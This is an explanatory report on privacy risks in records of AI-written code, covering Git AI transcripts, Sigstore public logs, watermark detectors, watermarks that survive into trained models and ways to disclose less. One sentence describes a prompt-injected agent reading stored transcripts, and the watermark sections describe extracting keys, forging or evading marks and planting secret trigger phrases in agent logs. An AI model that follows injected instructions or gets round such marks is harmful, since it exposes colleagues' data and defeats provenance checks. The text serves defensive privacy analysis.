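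An ordinary copy of a repository doesn't include Git AI's notes, but if the team has uploaded them, anyone with access to the repository can request them. Git AI keeps the transcripts elsewhere, and its team version can filter secrets and personal data out of them. Such filters can often detect a password by its format but are much less likely to detect a confidential plan.

In Git AI's team version, engineers and agents can look up the transcript behind a block of code. An attacker who misled one of those agents through prompt injection might therefore be able to read the transcripts too. Git AI also offers employers statistics on each contributor, including who uses agents effectively, so managers can use the same records to monitor their staff.

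### Public signature logs

Sigstore's usual signing method puts the signer's email address in a certificate and publishes the certificate in a public log, even if the login service keeps the address hidden. A search for one developer's address returned 112 entries, according to Sigstore's post *Privacy in Sigstore* (about May 2022).

Many log entries contain only a signature, a public key and the hash of the signed file. The hash doesn't reveal the file, but an outsider can test guesses against it. Someone who knew everything in a settings file except the timeout could hash the file with every value from 1 to 60 and see which hash matched. If a company later publishes a private file, anyone can connect it to the person who signed it. The times of the entries can also show when people work or how busy a company's agents are.

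GitHub's *Artifact attestations* explains that attestations for public repositories go into a public log that nobody can edit, while private repositories use a separate GitHub system without such a log. OpenSSF's *Build provenance for all package registries* advises sites that distribute software packages to check that a package is public before creating a signed build record, because the build details will become public too. According to npm's *Viewing package provenance*, visitors to npm, the main site for JavaScript packages, can see a package's build environment and follow links to the build run, the source commit and the log entry. If the source repository later becomes private or disappears, the package's page shows an error message.

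These records normally describe builds. If a company added the details from the timeout attestation, it could also publish the model, the session number and the names of Ana Silva and Ben Okoro.

It is unclear how easily outsiders can search the log. Version 2 of Rekor, the public log, has no search index, according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, so anyone looking for an entry must read through the log with their own software. However, *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* (Blauzvern and Martin-Jones, 2025) introduced a copy of the log in a public database that researchers can query easily. It is safer for a company to assume that a determined competitor can find its entries.

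### Who can run a detector

Most watermarks use the same secret key to add the mark and to detect it. The provider therefore keeps the key, and anyone who wants to check a text has to send it to the provider. Anthropic's detector, an online service still in private preview, works this way.

Sending Anthropic a file that Claude has just written discloses little, because Anthropic's systems produced it. But a company is more likely to want to check code from a contractor or an unregistered tool. A reliable result would require sending long passages, which might include colleagues' work or a customer's trade secrets. The company could remove passwords first, but the provider would still see how the program works.

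The European Commission's Guidelines recognise this problem for the text they cover. Under point 76, detectors should ideally run on the user's device and work inside isolated networks. Providers may use their own detection services until a shared tool exists that is secure, protects privacy and runs locally.

If a local detector contained the secret key, a skilled user could extract the key and forge the mark. A detector with a separate public key avoids this, but it lets everyone test text, including people who want to hide their use of AI or imitate the mark. A competitor could also run the detector on everything a company has published. A company avoids these problems if it marks its own agents' code with a tool like the one Choi and colleagues built, because it holds the key itself.

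### Traces in models trained on marked text

A watermark can also reveal what somebody used to train a model. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) had a model write 100,000 marked instruction-answer pairs, then trained a second model on various mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. They gave the second model marked text and checked which token it predicted at each position. A model that had never seen the watermark should predict the tokens the watermark favours only as often as chance, but this one predicted them slightly more often. The difference was so small that the test could require millions of tokens. When 5% of the training text was marked, the probability of such a result by chance was below 1 in 100,000.

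That test needs direct access to the second model's predictions, which a company that sells only a chat service would not normally provide. The test in *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers. The researchers trained 1,200 models on maths solutions written by a larger, watermarked model. They then collected each trained model's answers, along with text that the larger model wrote under its real key and under 999 decoy keys. They compared these texts by calculating how training on each would change a small test model. If a trained model's answers matched the real-key text more closely than the text from any decoy key, they concluded that the model had learned from the marked text.

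At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Chang and colleagues detected 79% of the trained models when the watermark depended on one preceding token, while an earlier method detected 29%. When it depended on three, the rates fell to 45% and about 1%. In a smaller test of SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's watermark, they detected 78% with three preceding tokens.

These rates are for models trained entirely on marked solutions. With three preceding tokens, the method did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text was marked. Further training on unmarked worked examples also hid much of the trace, though it remained in the models' weights. When Chang and colleagues questioned maths-trained models about code, they detected at most 5% of them at a 1% false positive rate. This is weak evidence about models trained on marked code, but code usually carries a weaker watermark.

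Agents' action logs can also leave a trace in models trained on them. In *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories*, Meng, Gong and colleagues (2026) added an extra command to some logs, such as one that lists a file's details just after the agent creates it, and put a secret phrase in the prompt. A model trained on these logs runs the extra command more often when the prompt contains the phrase. Detection had an average AUROC of 0.943 across maths, web search and software engineering agents. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that a model can acquire a mark from the scores that another model gives its answers, without training on any marked text.

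Providers have the most to gain, because they can use marks to check whether competitors trained models on their output without permission. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) applies the same idea to models that may have trained on a benchmark's questions. Meng and colleagues want to protect people who publish expensive agent logs.

If a software company trained a model on a repository full of agents' work and sold access to that model, a provider might find its own watermark in the model and suspect the company. The trace would not show whether the company had permission. A badly designed test could also lead a provider to accuse an innocent company. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns that a model with a similar style to the provider's may seem to have learned the watermark unless the watermark acts on each token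 separately.

### How to reveal less

A public label can carry a random session number instead of a name and a link. The company can keep a restricted log that connects the number to Ana, the model and the transcript, so that an investigator can still look them up. A plain hash of Ana's email address would not protect her, because an outsider could hash every employee's address and compare the results.

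Sigstore suggests a login service that adds a secret value before hashing, which would give each signer a constant but meaningless identifier. Users could then tell that the same person had signed two releases without learning who it was. A company can also run its own private copy of Sigstore, but this takes a lot of work, and fewer outsiders will be watching for misuse.

Before publishing a repository, a company can remove its trailers, notes and trace records. Removing a trailer breaks the commit's signature, so it may be simpler to publish the files as one new commit and keep a private record of the original history. Publishing this way doesn't remove any watermarks or entries in a public log, so the company has to decide what to disclose before it signs anything.

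Point 94 of the Commission's Guidelines limits personal data in marks under Article 50(2), because these marks are meant to show how content was made, not who made it. Providers should not process information about the creator for marking or detection, and should delete any other personal data once it is no longer needed for detection. A watermark containing a customer number would be hard to reconcile with these limits.

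Article 50(2) doesn't cover code, but EU data protection law still applies to the names in a company's labels and logs. It also applies to a random session number if the company can connect that number to Ana. The company therefore has to justify how long it keeps the record linking the two, but if it deletes that record too soon, an investigator will be unable to look up the session number on the faulty commit.
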